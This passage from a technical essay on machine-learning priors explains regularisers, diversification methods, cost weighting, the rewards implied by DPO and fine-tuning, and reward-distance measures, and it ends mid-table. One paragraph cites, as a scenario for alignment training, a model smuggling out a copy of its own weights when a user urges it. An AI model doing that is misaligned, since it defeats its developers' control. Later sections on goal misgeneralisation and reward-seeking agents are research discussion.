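With equal penalties on both weights, the learner picks the pair with the smallest w₁² + w₂² among those that sum to 1, which is (0.5, 0.5). If the penalty on colour is ten times heavier, the learner minimises w₁² + 10w₂² and picks (10/11, 1/11). For the round blue object, the first pair gives 0 and the second gives 10/11 − 1/11 = 9/11, or about 0.82. The heavier penalty amounts to a prior for the colour weight about 3.2 times narrower than the one for the shape weight.

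These figures assume that the penalty is weak compared with the evidence from the examples. A stronger penalty would pull the sum of the weights below 1, and more examples would bring it back up. But the ratio between the weights would stay at 1 to 1 or 10 to 1, however many examples the learner saw. The factor of ten comes entirely from the developer, and it would make the learner perform worse if the person had wanted red objects.

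Even without the penalty, ordinary gradient descent starting from zero weights shows the same preference and ends at (0.5, 0.5), because the two weights receive the same update at every step. The preference also depends on the units. If the learner recorded colour as ±0.32 instead of ±1, the colour weight would have to be about 3.1 times as large to have the same effect, so equal penalties would count about ten times as heavily against using colour. Goodman's point about vocabulary applies here too.

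### Penalties that correct the algorithm

A regulariser can help without supplying knowledge about the answer. Grosse (2013), in *Prior knowledge and overfitting*, fitted a linear model with 100 features to artificial data. Without a penalty, the error on new cases rose as the number of examples approached 100, because matching every example exactly by then required very large weights. A squared penalty removed the problem.

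Grosse then centred the penalty on the exact opposite of the correct weights. With few examples, this was worse than no penalty. But it still removed the peak in the error near 100 examples, and it continued to do better than no penalty as the number of examples grew. Grosse concluded that the penalty in this case encoded knowledge about how the algorithm goes wrong, not about where good solutions are.

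The same misinformed penalty would do much more harm in the shape-and-colour example. Suppose the intended weights are (1, 0) and the penalty is centred on (−1, 0). The closest pair that sums to 1 is (0, 1), so the learner would judge by colour alone. More examples of the same kind would never correct this, because they never separate the two features and only the penalty determines how the weight is split between them. Grosse's data varied in all 100 features, so enough examples could determine every weight.

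### Dropout, altered copies and drift

Dropout, which Steiner used as an example of knowledge built into training, can also act as a penalty. Grosse notes that its inventors meant it to prevent *co-adaptation*, in which two parts of a network respond to nearly the same thing and develop large opposing weights that mostly cancel. The weights (5, −4) are an example, and they work only as long as shape and colour agree.

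Suppose training switches each feature off half the time, at random, and doubles it the rest of the time so that the average is unchanged. For the training objects, the average squared error is then

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + w₂².

The last two terms come from the random switching and are exactly a squared penalty applied equally to both weights. The weights (5, −4) now have an average error of 41, while (1, 0) has 1 and (0.5, 0.5) has 0.5. The error is lowest at (1/3, 1/3). Unlike a fixed prior, this penalty is added again for every example, so its influence doesn't fade as examples accumulate. It also treats the two features alike, so the output for a round blue object is still 0.

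*Data augmentation* can break the tie. The developer adds altered copies of the training examples and keeps their labels, for instance by recolouring each round red object blue and still labelling it +1. Only (1, 0) fits both the originals and the copies. Nobody observed the copies' labels, which rest on the developer's claim that colour doesn't matter. Developers routinely make such claims. For example, they often train chest X-ray classifiers on mirrored copies, which is reasonable for detecting pneumonia but would be a mistake for detecting dextrocardia, a condition in which the heart lies on the right.

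*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes something similar for AI systems that may face high-stakes decisions. Developers would generate many scenarios around a key decision, such as whether the model should smuggle out a copy of its own weights when a user argues for it, and vary the details that should make no difference. Someone has to know which details those are, as with moving the coin in CoinRun.

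A penalty centred on an earlier model can also discourage *drift* from it during fine-tuning. Suppose the earlier model has weights (0.6, 0). The closest pair that sums to 1 is (0.8, 0.2). Moving to this pair changes the sum of the weights but not the difference between them, so the model still gives 0.6 for the round blue object.

For language models, the penalty usually measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from those of the reference model. It constrains the model only on the kinds of input for which developers compute it. If they computed it only on round red and square blue objects, it would restrict the sum of the weights but not their difference.

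### Training rules that disagree

All these methods commit the learner to one rule before anyone has checked which rule the person meant. An alternative is to find several rules that fit the examples and then ask which is right. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) do this using a network with one shared body and several output layers, or heads. In their example, every cow in the photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. One head might learn to recognise the animal and another the background, and labelling one photograph of a cow in the desert would show which head is right.

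The method, DivDis, needs a second set of photographs, without labels, in which animals and backgrounds appear in other combinations. Its loss has three parts:

error on the labelled examples + λ₁ × mutual information + λ₂ × imbalance.

*Mutual information* measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's on the unlabelled set. If that set contained all four combinations of shape and colour equally often, a shape head and a colour head would have mutual information of zero. Two identical heads would have 1 bit, as would a head and its exact opposite. A rule and its opposite rely on the same feature, so Lee and colleagues don't simply reward disagreement. The imbalance term stops a head from giving every unlabelled photograph the same answer, which would also give it zero mutual information with the others.

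After training, the developer obtains labels for the few photographs on which the heads disagree most and keeps the most accurate head. The developer can sometimes choose a head without new labels by looking at heat maps that show which part of a training image each head relies on.

In one test on photographs of birds, every waterbird in the labelled set appeared against water and every landbird against land. Lee and colleagues scored each method by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background, out of four, that it handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4%, and an ordinary pair of networks scored 34.8%. Choosing the better of the two ordinary networks raised their score only to 36.0%, because both had learned much the same rule. DivDis also did better with four labels from the new conditions than two other methods did with 128.

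The results were weaker on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. DivDis scored 55.0% on the worst group, while the best competing method reached 81.1% when developers could tune it with labels that identified the groups. Without those labels, the best competing method scored 40.6%.

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that such methods depend heavily on the unlabelled data. They compared DivDis with D-BAT, which trains a second rule to contradict the first on every unlabelled example. D-BAT worked best when the two features always disagreed in the unlabelled set, and DivDis worked best when they agreed half the time. In the shape-and-colour example, if D-BAT's first rule is colour, its second can be shape only if shape and colour never agree in the unlabelled set. A method could lose up to 30 percentage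 points of accuracy away from its best conditions.

The network's inductive bias mattered too. Replacing the best combination of network design and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. With the labelled data held fixed, D-BAT reached 89.2% with a simple network and 56.7% with a ResNet when it used one unlabelled set. When it used another, the simple network fell to 55.4% and the ResNet rose to 77.0%.

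Training more rules didn't help D-BAT on the bird photographs, where its best rule scored 57.1% whether it trained two or five. Benoit and colleagues also proved that a learner can have almost twice as many rules as unlabelled examples, with each pair of rules disagreeing on at least half of those examples, and still have no rule that beats guessing.

The email table contains a small example of this. Suppose the person wants to see only colleagues' urgent messages, but the learner has found three other rules. The first shows all urgent messages. The second shows colleagues' urgent messages and strangers' messages with attachments. The third shows colleagues' urgent messages and strangers' messages that are urgent or have an attachment, but not both. All three rules fit the five labels, and each pair disagrees on two of the three unlabelled kinds of message. Each rule is also wrong about two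 of those three kinds. Asking the person would reveal the errors, but choosing among these three rules could not correct them.

Armstrong and his co-authors applied the same idea to reward functions and called it *concept extrapolation*. After the usual training in *CoinRun*, their agent explored 50 levels without rewards, with the coin in a random place. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could look at one high-scoring image for each candidate and pick the one that showed success.

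After the person chose a reward, the agent trained further on it and collected the coin in 71.70% of random levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A "prudent" version, which maximised the average of the two rewards without asking anyone, reached 65.42%. Averaging helps in this game because an agent can usually get the coin and still reach the end, but it would not help in Armstrong's rocket when the AI has to sacrifice either the passenger or the dice.

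The evidence for concept extrapolation is thin. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't examine how it found the second reward, and the test covered a single game. The paper also doesn't compare the agent with one trained on the true reward in random levels. Part of the remaining 28% failure rate may be due to monsters and lava rather than a wrong goal.

### When the cost of errors goes into the loss

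People often also know how bad each kind of mistake would be, which the examples don't state. A doctor might consider a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A common practice is to make errors on pneumonia images count 99 times as much in the loss. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Misaligned by Design* and found that it served the doctor's purpose less well than training without the weighting and applying it afterwards.

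The alternative starts with ordinary training, in which the model learns a probability q for each class. The developer then multiplies each probability by the weight w for that class and rescales:

adjusted probability of class y = w_y q_y / (sum of w × q over all classes).

If the model gives pneumonia a probability of 2%, the adjusted figure is 1.98/(1.98 + 0.98), or about 67%. The system then reports the class with the highest adjusted figure, so it errs on the side of diagnosing pneumonia, as the doctor wants.

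The first application used 91,324 chest X-rays and a 121-layer network. The second used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images, and a vision transformer network. The team emphasised one class at a time, giving it 99 times the weight of every other class, and trained five models for each method. For the X-rays, they also tried weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency. They scored both methods on the weighted loss, where lower is better, and on a measure of the final classifications that gives extra credit for correct answers on the emphasised class.

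| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, costs in training | Weighted loss, costs applied afterwards | Classification score, costs in training | Classification score, costs applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
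| Rare classes (inverse frequency) | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

In every row, models trained on the weighted loss had a worse weighted loss than models adjusted after training. The gap was 7% for pneumonia, 27% for cats and 1.4% for infiltration, a cloudiness in the lung. Except for infiltration, the worst of the five models adjusted after training beat the best of the five trained on the weighted loss. Later adjustment improved the final classifications less, and in two cases not at all, because a better probability often leaves the top answer unchanged.

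The costs themselves still mattered. For pneumonia, a model trained without costs and never adjusted did worse than one trained with them.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two effects of the loss. It determines which answer is best given what the model has learned, and how much the model gains from learning more. With a weight of 99 to 1, the best output for an image with a 10% chance of pneumonia is about 92%, and for one with a 90% chance it is 99.9%. Because these outputs are so similar, the model gains less from learning to tell the two images apart.

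Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia, and a model learns to divide them into two equal groups with risks of 10% and 90%. This reduces the ordinary loss by 53% but the weighted loss by only 31%. Multiplying all the weights by the same number would not fix this, because developers would have to shrink the training steps to compensate.

This explanation fits the CIFAR results better than the pneumonia result. The paper acknowledges that weighting can increase the incentive to learn when probabilities are extreme, and only about 0.3% of the training X-rays showed pneumonia. At that rate, if a two-class model learned to identify the 1% of patients at greatest risk, of whom 20% had pneumonia, the weighted loss would fall by 48% and the ordinary loss by 37%, the opposite of the pattern above. The real task had many classes, so this doesn't refute the explanation, but something else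 may have contributed. For example, the weighted models may have relied too much on the peculiarities of the roughly 200 training images that showed pneumonia.

The practical finding doesn't depend on the explanation, but it comes from only two applications in a working paper that, as Autor and colleagues note, had not been peer reviewed. Related work that treated pneumonia as a yes-or-no question found much smaller effects. The remedy also requires a system that outputs probabilities a developer can adjust, and the paper doesn't cover systems that take a series of actions.

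Bayes' rule suggests why multiplying an example's loss has such a different effect from penalizing the model's weights. A penalty on the weights corresponds to a prior over them. Multiplying an example's loss by 99 raises its likelihood to the 99th power, as if the learner had seen 99 separate patients with identical X-rays. The doctor's view of how serious each error is contains no information about what pneumonia looks like, so it belongs in the decision made after learning. Multiplying losses also can't resolve an ambiguity. If errors on round red objects counted 99 times as much, every pair of model weights that sums to 1 would still fit perfectly.

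### A loss term for understanding people

A developer who knows that shape matters more than colour can express this with a single number. Steiner asked whether a loss term could do the same for human values, by encouraging an AI to see people the way they see one another, as having beliefs and desires and making mistakes.

A model in which people always choose what is best for them implies that people who buy lottery tickets value the tickets for their own sake, while a model that allows for mistakes has the ambiguity that Mindermann and Armstrong described. Steiner noted that neural networks also have far more adjustable weights than their examples can determine, yet often generalise well, partly because of regularisers. Perhaps a suitable regulariser could also favour the way people ordinarily explain behaviour.

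Nobody knows how to write a regulariser that separates people's wishes from their mistakes. Preferring short explanations doesn't do it. The way people understand each other is fuzzy and full of exceptions, so Steiner expected the right term to be far too complicated to write by hand, unlike a squared penalty, which takes one line. Developers would have to learn it from examples, perhaps of people judging whether someone wanted an outcome or brought it about by mistake. But many terms would fit those examples too, and choosing among them would need another regulariser, which would raise the same problem.

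According to a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), training may result in goal misgeneralisation if exactly the same policies are optimal for two substantially different goals in all the training conditions. Learning the loss term moves this ambiguity to a new set of examples, and removes it only if those examples distinguish the candidate terms.

The best reply is that each step of the regress can be easier than the one before. People constantly judge whether others meant what they did, and they often agree, so examples for the second step are plentiful. A model pretrained on human writing has already been trained on many such judgements, and may need only a few examples to pick out the right concept. Xu and colleagues' meta-learned starting weights are in effect a regulariser learned from other tasks, and they improved results on new ones. Developers can also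 stop the regress by asking people. They could train several candidate terms that agree on the cases people have judged, find cases where the candidates disagree, and have people judge those too.

Steiner also suspected that any model flexible enough to learn human values could predict people equally well in some inhuman way. Even so, a loss term can still work, because it has to penalise the inhuman descriptions more than the human one but need not rule them out. For example, after the developer penalises colour more heavily, the weights (0, 1) still fit every example, but the learner no longer selects them over (1, 0).

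This reply depends on people being able to judge the cases where the candidates differ. People can say whether a commuter who overslept wanted to miss her train, but they have much less evidence to judge by if the candidates differ only about what she would want after ten weeks of reflection, or about situations that no one has ever faced.

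## The reward function that a training objective implies

The penalty that keeps a language model close to an earlier one also helps researchers derive the reward that a loss implies. The derivation starts with an explicit reward.

### From reward to policy and back

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer y after a prompt x, and let π_ref(y|x) be the reference model's probability for the same answer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers fit a reward function r(x, y) to people's judgements of answers. They then train the model to make

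average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

as large as possible, where the average runs over the model's own answers. The second term is the penalty for departing from the reference model, and β sets its size.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

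where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers sum to 1. The objective then becomes

β log Z(x) − β × average of log(π(y|x)/π*(y|x)).

The first term doesn't depend on the model. The average in the second is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between π and π*, which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. With β = 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to any other answer by about 2.7.

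Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it affects neither the best policy nor any comparison between two answers to that prompt. Researchers therefore drop it, and the rest is the implied reward.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives each of two answers, A and B, a probability of 0.2. The trained model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.1. The implied reward is 0.1 × ln 3, or about 0.110, for A and 0.1 × ln 0.5, or about −0.069, for B.

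### Learning from comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits this reward to pairs of answers. It assumes that people choose between them according to the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which someone prefers A to B with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The modelled preference depends only on the difference between the rewards, so the unknown Z(x) cancels. In the example, the difference is about 0.179, which gives a modelled probability of about 54.5% that A is preferred.

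The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the pairs people compared. Before training, every answer has an implied reward of 0, so the modelled preference is 50% and the loss is 0.693. The loss falls to 0.608 when the modelled preference is 54.5%. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and gives more weight to pairs that the implied reward ranks wrongly. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF for controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue.

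A small β requires large changes in the model. To represent a 90% preference for A over B with β = 0.1, training has to multiply A's odds against B by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The change per token is much smaller, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a 200-token answer, an average change of about 12% per token is enough.

An answer can have a high implied reward and still be unlikely. Suppose the reference model had given A a probability of 0.02 and B 0.5, and training changed these to 0.06 and 0.25. A's probability has again tripled and B's has again halved, so the implied rewards, the modelled preference and the loss are the same as before. But the model is still about four times as likely to give B, the answer people rejected, as it is to give A.

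In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude from such cases that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if RLHF's best policy favours the answers that people preferred, and they add constraints to the objective to enforce this. Their conclusion seems too strong. RLHF's best policy can also favour B when the reference model strongly does, as they acknowledge, and the formula linking reward to policy still holds. If people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model and the data covered every pair of answers, both methods would have the same optimum. But they are right to warn developers that a falling DPO loss doesn't show that a model has come to favour the preferred answers.

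### The reward in plain imitation

Supervised fine-tuning learns from demonstrations alone, without comparisons. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Imitation* that it is still a special case of *inverse Q-learning*, a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

The proof treats writing as a decision process. The state s is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action a is the next token, and each action simply adds its token to the text. A language model computes a number for every possible next token, called a *logit*, and turns the logits into probabilities:

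π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all tokens.

The logits are labeled Q because *From r to Q* (2024) had already shown that, for DPO, they can represent the best total reward obtainable by choosing each token, including the maximum causal entropy model's bonus for randomness. With no discounting, Q(s, a) is the token's reward plus V of the next state, so the token's reward is Q(s, a) − V(next state).

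Inverse Q-learning searches for the Q function directly, instead of alternating between a reward and a policy. For each demonstration, it maximises the sum of these token rewards, minus V at the start. The V subtracted in each token's reward can be grouped with the Q of the next token. V is zero once the answer is finished, so the total becomes the sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) over the demonstrated tokens. This equals the sum of their log-probabilities, which supervised fine-tuning also maximises.

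The equivalence doesn't determine the reward of any particular token. Suppose a demonstration has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. Adding the same constant to every logit in a state changes V but not the probabilities, so the following two cases describe the same behaviour.

| V at the start | V after the first token | Reward for the first token | Reward for the second token | Rewards minus V at the start |
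|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.31 | 1.78 | −0.92 |
| 1 | 4 | −3.69 | 3.78 | −0.92 |

The loss is the same in both rows, although the first token has a positive reward in one and a large negative reward in the other. The rewards in the two rows differ by potential shaping, which is the same ambiguity as in the commuter's rewards.

The proof also assumes that future rewards aren't discounted and that the method places no extra penalty on the reward function. A second theorem in the paper bounds the error in the reward in terms of the error in the policy, but it requires a strongly convex penalty (one curved at least as much as some parabola), so its guarantee doesn't follow from the equivalence.

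Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, derived a similar result differently. They began with the objective of matching the expert's distribution of states and actions while staying close to the base model. If mismatch is measured by total variation, and with a simplifying assumption about the initial reward, this objective reduces to supervised fine-tuning. The base model then appears only in a constant, so the loss doesn't keep the trained model close to it. To compensate, they lowered the learning rate during fine-tuning. The largest gain in win rate, measured after a later round of DPO, was from 15.6% to 21.5%. Smaller steps can help for other reasons too, so this gain only weakly supports the theory.

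### Training on the recovered reward

Li, Vu and colleagues then used the recovered reward for further training. The log-probability of each token is a shaped version of the reward, so in theory it should serve. But log-probabilities are never positive, and a model that simply maximises their sum benefits from stopping early. The researchers therefore subtracted the log-probability that a copy of the model, saved halfway through fine-tuning, gave to the same token:

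reward = log π_final(a|s) − log π_halfway(a|s).

They fine-tuned four pretrained models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 100,000 demonstrations and then applied reinforcement learning with this reward on the same prompts. They used GPT-4o to compare the resulting models' responses with those of the models that were only fine-tuned, on three collections of instructions. The models trained with reinforcement learning won between 55.2% and 66.8% of the time. When the researchers used the plain log-probability as the reward instead, they won between 40.3% and 50.6% of the time.

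In one illustration, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal $10 an hour for five hours of overtime. The researchers altered a correct solution to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit. This shows how a reward for each token could locate an error, though a single altered solution can't show how reliably it would do so.

Under the theory's own objective, which includes the bonus for randomness, the fine-tuned model is already the best policy for its implied reward, so further training on that reward would add nothing. The reward that produced the gains instead compares two stages of training, and maximising it continues the change between them. For example, if the second half of fine-tuning raised an answer's probability from 20% to 30%, and the penalty for leaving the fine-tuned model is β = 1, the best policy multiplies that 30% by another 1.5 before rescaling.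 The gains therefore don't show that fine-tuning had hidden a better goal in the model.

### One divided by the probability

The reward in the inverse Q-learning proof corresponds to the policy that fine-tuning aims for. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked instead for a reward that would produce the same updates as fine-tuning.

In the basic *policy gradient* method of reinforcement learning, the model generates an answer y, and the weights move by an amount proportional to

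r(x, y) × ∇log π(y|x),

where ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. Supervised fine-tuning moves the weights along ∇log π(y*|x) for the demonstrated answer y*, without generating anything. The two updates are equal on average if the reward is 1/π(y*|x) for the demonstrated answer and zero for every other answer. A model that gives y* a probability of 0.01 would generate it once in a hundred attempts and receive a reward of 100 each time, which averages to 1.

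This identity is exact whenever the model gives y* nonzero probability. But it holds for one update at a time, with the reward frozen at its current value. If the reward changed along with the model, its average would be 1 for every such model, so maximising that average would not distinguish between them.

The rewards that the two readings derive from the same loss also move in opposite directions. As training raises the probability of y* from 0.01 to 0.5, its log-probability rises from −4.6 to −0.7, while 1/π falls from 100 to 2. Neither is the only reward implied by supervised fine-tuning, since the log-probability reproduces the policy and 1/π reproduces the updates.

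Wu and colleagues argue that the 1/π reward causes instability and poor generalisation. The reward is zero for anything but an exact match, and very large when the model gives the demonstration a low probability. Their correction, *dynamic fine-tuning* (DFT), makes the reward for each demonstrated token 1. It multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token and treats this multiplier as a constant when calculating the update.

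The table shows the effect on a single token whose probability is p. The last two columns show how fast the loss falls as the token's logit rises.

| p | Reward 1/p | Ordinary fine-tuning, 1 − p | DFT, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The figure for ordinary fine-tuning never exceeds 1, however large the reward becomes, because the model learns directly from the demonstration without having to generate it first. The argument from instability is therefore weaker than a reward of 100 makes it seem. DFT does clearly change which tokens the model learns from. It nearly ignores the low-probability tokens that ordinary fine-tuning concentrates on.

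For mathematics this helped a great deal. The researchers trained five models on 100,000 worked problems and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

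The correction was less successful for medical knowledge. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its average accuracy from 31.4% to 33.4%, but DFT lowered it to 29.2%. With 100,000 questions, DFT reached 38.1% and ordinary fine-tuning reached 35.7%. Zhu and colleagues blame a feedback loop in which the model concentrates more and more on the demonstrations to which it already assigns high probability, and drifts away from the original model. Adding a KL penalty to DFT raised accuracy after 10,000 questions to 42.0%, but ordinary fine-tuning with the same kind of penalty reached only 31.0%.

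The difference between maths and medicine makes sense if the maths models already had most of the skills they needed. A model gives low probability to the tokens that state a medical fact it doesn't know. Under DFT, demonstrations change a model least where they conflict most with its earlier training, so the method relies more heavily on the prior.

### Implicit and explicit reward models

Developers can also use the implied reward as a *reward model* to score answers. An explicit reward model has an extra output layer that converts the network's internal representation of an answer into a score. An implicit one uses β log(π/π_ref) as the score. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same loss, yet several studies have found that implicit models usually rank unfamiliar answers less accurately. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the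 reason in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

Contrary to one suggestion, an implicit model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them. The formula shows why, since raising an answer's probability from one in a trillion to ten in a trillion adds as much implied reward as raising it from 5% to 50%. The researchers confirmed this with *Hamiltonian cycles*, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model ranked a correct route above an incorrect one in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but the implicit model never generated a correct route.

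Razin and colleagues traced the problem to the exact wording of answers. They trained both kinds of model to rank four ways of agreeing with a statement above four ways of disagreeing. Both ranked the original wordings perfectly. When they paraphrased the answers, the explicit model still scored 100%, but the implicit one scored about 2%, so it almost always ranked disagreement higher. An explicit model scores its internal representation of an answer, which is similar for answers with similar meanings. In an implicit model, raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another with the same meaning.

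They then tested six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on more realistic data. The table shows how often each kind of reward model ranked a pair of answers correctly.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
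| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Differently worded mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row is an important exception, which the paper leaves for future work to explain. Implicit models were worse at handling new wordings, but not new subjects.

Work from 2026 mostly finds that implicit reward models have a disadvantage, but it doesn't isolate the cause. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, an implicit reward model from a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.4%, while a strong explicit model averaged 70.0%. The two models differ in their training data and base networks as well as in how they calculate rewards. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that explicit models can score new answers the language model generates during training, while standard DPO learns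 only from a fixed set of comparisons and can generalise poorly if that set is narrow.

### Objective, intention and goal

An implied reward may not match what anyone intended. If people comparing answers in a hurry tend to choose the longer one, DPO will make long answers more probable, and the implied reward will be higher for longer answers. Any preference these people have for accuracy affects the reward only if it influenced their choices.

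The formula also assigns rewards in states that no demonstration contains. A network trained to imitate the pilots in Armstrong's rocket would give every acceleration some probability in those states, and therefore an implied reward. These rewards would come from the network's design and earlier training, and they could favour braking that kills the passenger.

The fact that a model maximises its implied reward does not show that this reward is the model's own goal. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that, once the objective includes the KL penalty, any policy is the best one for its own implied reward, provided it gives no probability to answers the reference model rules out. If someone scrambled a model's weights at random, the formula would still produce a reward that the scrambled model maximised. Mindermann and Armstrong's empty explanation, which rewards a person for doing whatever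 they do, has the same defect.

The implied reward also depends on choices outside the trained model, such as the reference model. In the first example, the trained model gives answer A a probability of 0.6, and the implied reward is 0.110. If the reference model gave A a probability of 0.9, the implied reward would be −0.041. The trained model's weights and behaviour would be the same, so the change of sign can't mean that its goal has reversed. In the Hamiltonian cycle experiment, treating the implied reward as a goal would imply that the model aimed at correct routes, although it never produced one.

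Even an explicit reward may not become an agent's goal, as Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. In one of Turner's examples, a person rewards an agent for putting rubbish in a bin. The computations active then concern rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those, and the agent needn't have any concept of reward. Turner didn't rule out agents that want reward, but he thought it was a mistake to assume that training produces them by default.

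The CoinRun agents fit this account. They received rewards only for collecting coins, but learned to run to the right.

A critic could reply that such habits survive only while they earn as much reward as the alternatives. An agent that understood its training and sought reward for its own sake would do well in every training situation, including those where simpler habits fail, so long and varied training might favour it. The shield experiment supports part of this reply, since agents trained on longer episodes lost their excessive preference for shields. But they learned behaviour that earned more reward, which doesn't require wanting reward itself. The reply is also strongest for agents capable enough to reason about how people train them, whereas those experiments used small networks in simple games.

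In DPO and supervised fine-tuning, the model receives no separate reward signal during training, so the closest equivalent to seeking reward would be trying to match the training data. A capable model might conceivably come to do that, but the implied reward couldn't show it, because it is calculated only from the model's probabilities and the reference model's. Two models with identical probabilities have identical implied rewards, even if one is trying to match its examples and the other has only learned to write like them.

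## What a calculus of implicit rewards would need

The formula for an implied reward turns any policy into a reward function, but it gives no way to measure how close that function is to what people wanted, or to combine it with a second reward. A *calculus* of implicit rewards would be a set of rules for stating, comparing, combining and extending reward functions that nobody wrote down. It would cover both inferred rewards and rewards implied by a loss, and relate them to the unstated preferences developers hope they capture.

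No published theory appears to be called a "calculus of implicit rewards". The paper with the closest name, *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022), treats a decision process as a network of states and shows that potential shaping behaves like a gradient in physics. Without discounting, shaping adds the same amount to every path between two states, just as the net climb between two points on a hill is the same by every path. The paper concerns equivalence between rewards, so the other parts of a calculus have to be assembled from separate results that rest on different assumptions.

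### How far apart two rewards are

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so testing its behaviour doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite. Comparing the rewards number by number doesn't work either, because doubling every reward can change the numbers a lot without changing which behaviour is best.

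Their measure, EPIC, first adjusts both rewards so that potential shaping no longer affects them. It then computes

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions. The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, and 1 for exact opposites. Suppose the user values A, B and C at 10, 5 and 0, and the agent values them at 10, 0 and 5. For a single choice among the three, ρ is 0.5 and the distance is also 0.5.

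An agent that plans with the learned reward also loses at most a constant times the distance, even in an untested environment, provided the chosen transitions cover what the agent does there. The constant can be large because it includes a factor of 16/(1 − γ), which is 160 when γ = 0.9.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that this bound compares the loss with the size of the rewards. They would compare it with the gap between the best and worst totals that any policy can get, because a loss of 1 is trivial if totals range over 1,000 and disastrous if they range over 1. Their own family of distances ignores S′-redistribution as well as shaping and scale. One version works like this:

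1. Choose any fixed policy and calculate V(s), the total it can expect from each state.
2. Replace each reward with the average of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over the states the action may lead to.
3. Divide the results by their overall size, such as the square root of the sum of their squares.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of numbers.

The commuter's three rewards provide a small test. They differ only by shaping, so step 2 should make them identical. Suppose the fixed policy is to take the bus from home and the train from the station.

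| | Original reward | Φ = 0 at home, 20 at station | Φ = 9 at home, 10 at station | Each of the three after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
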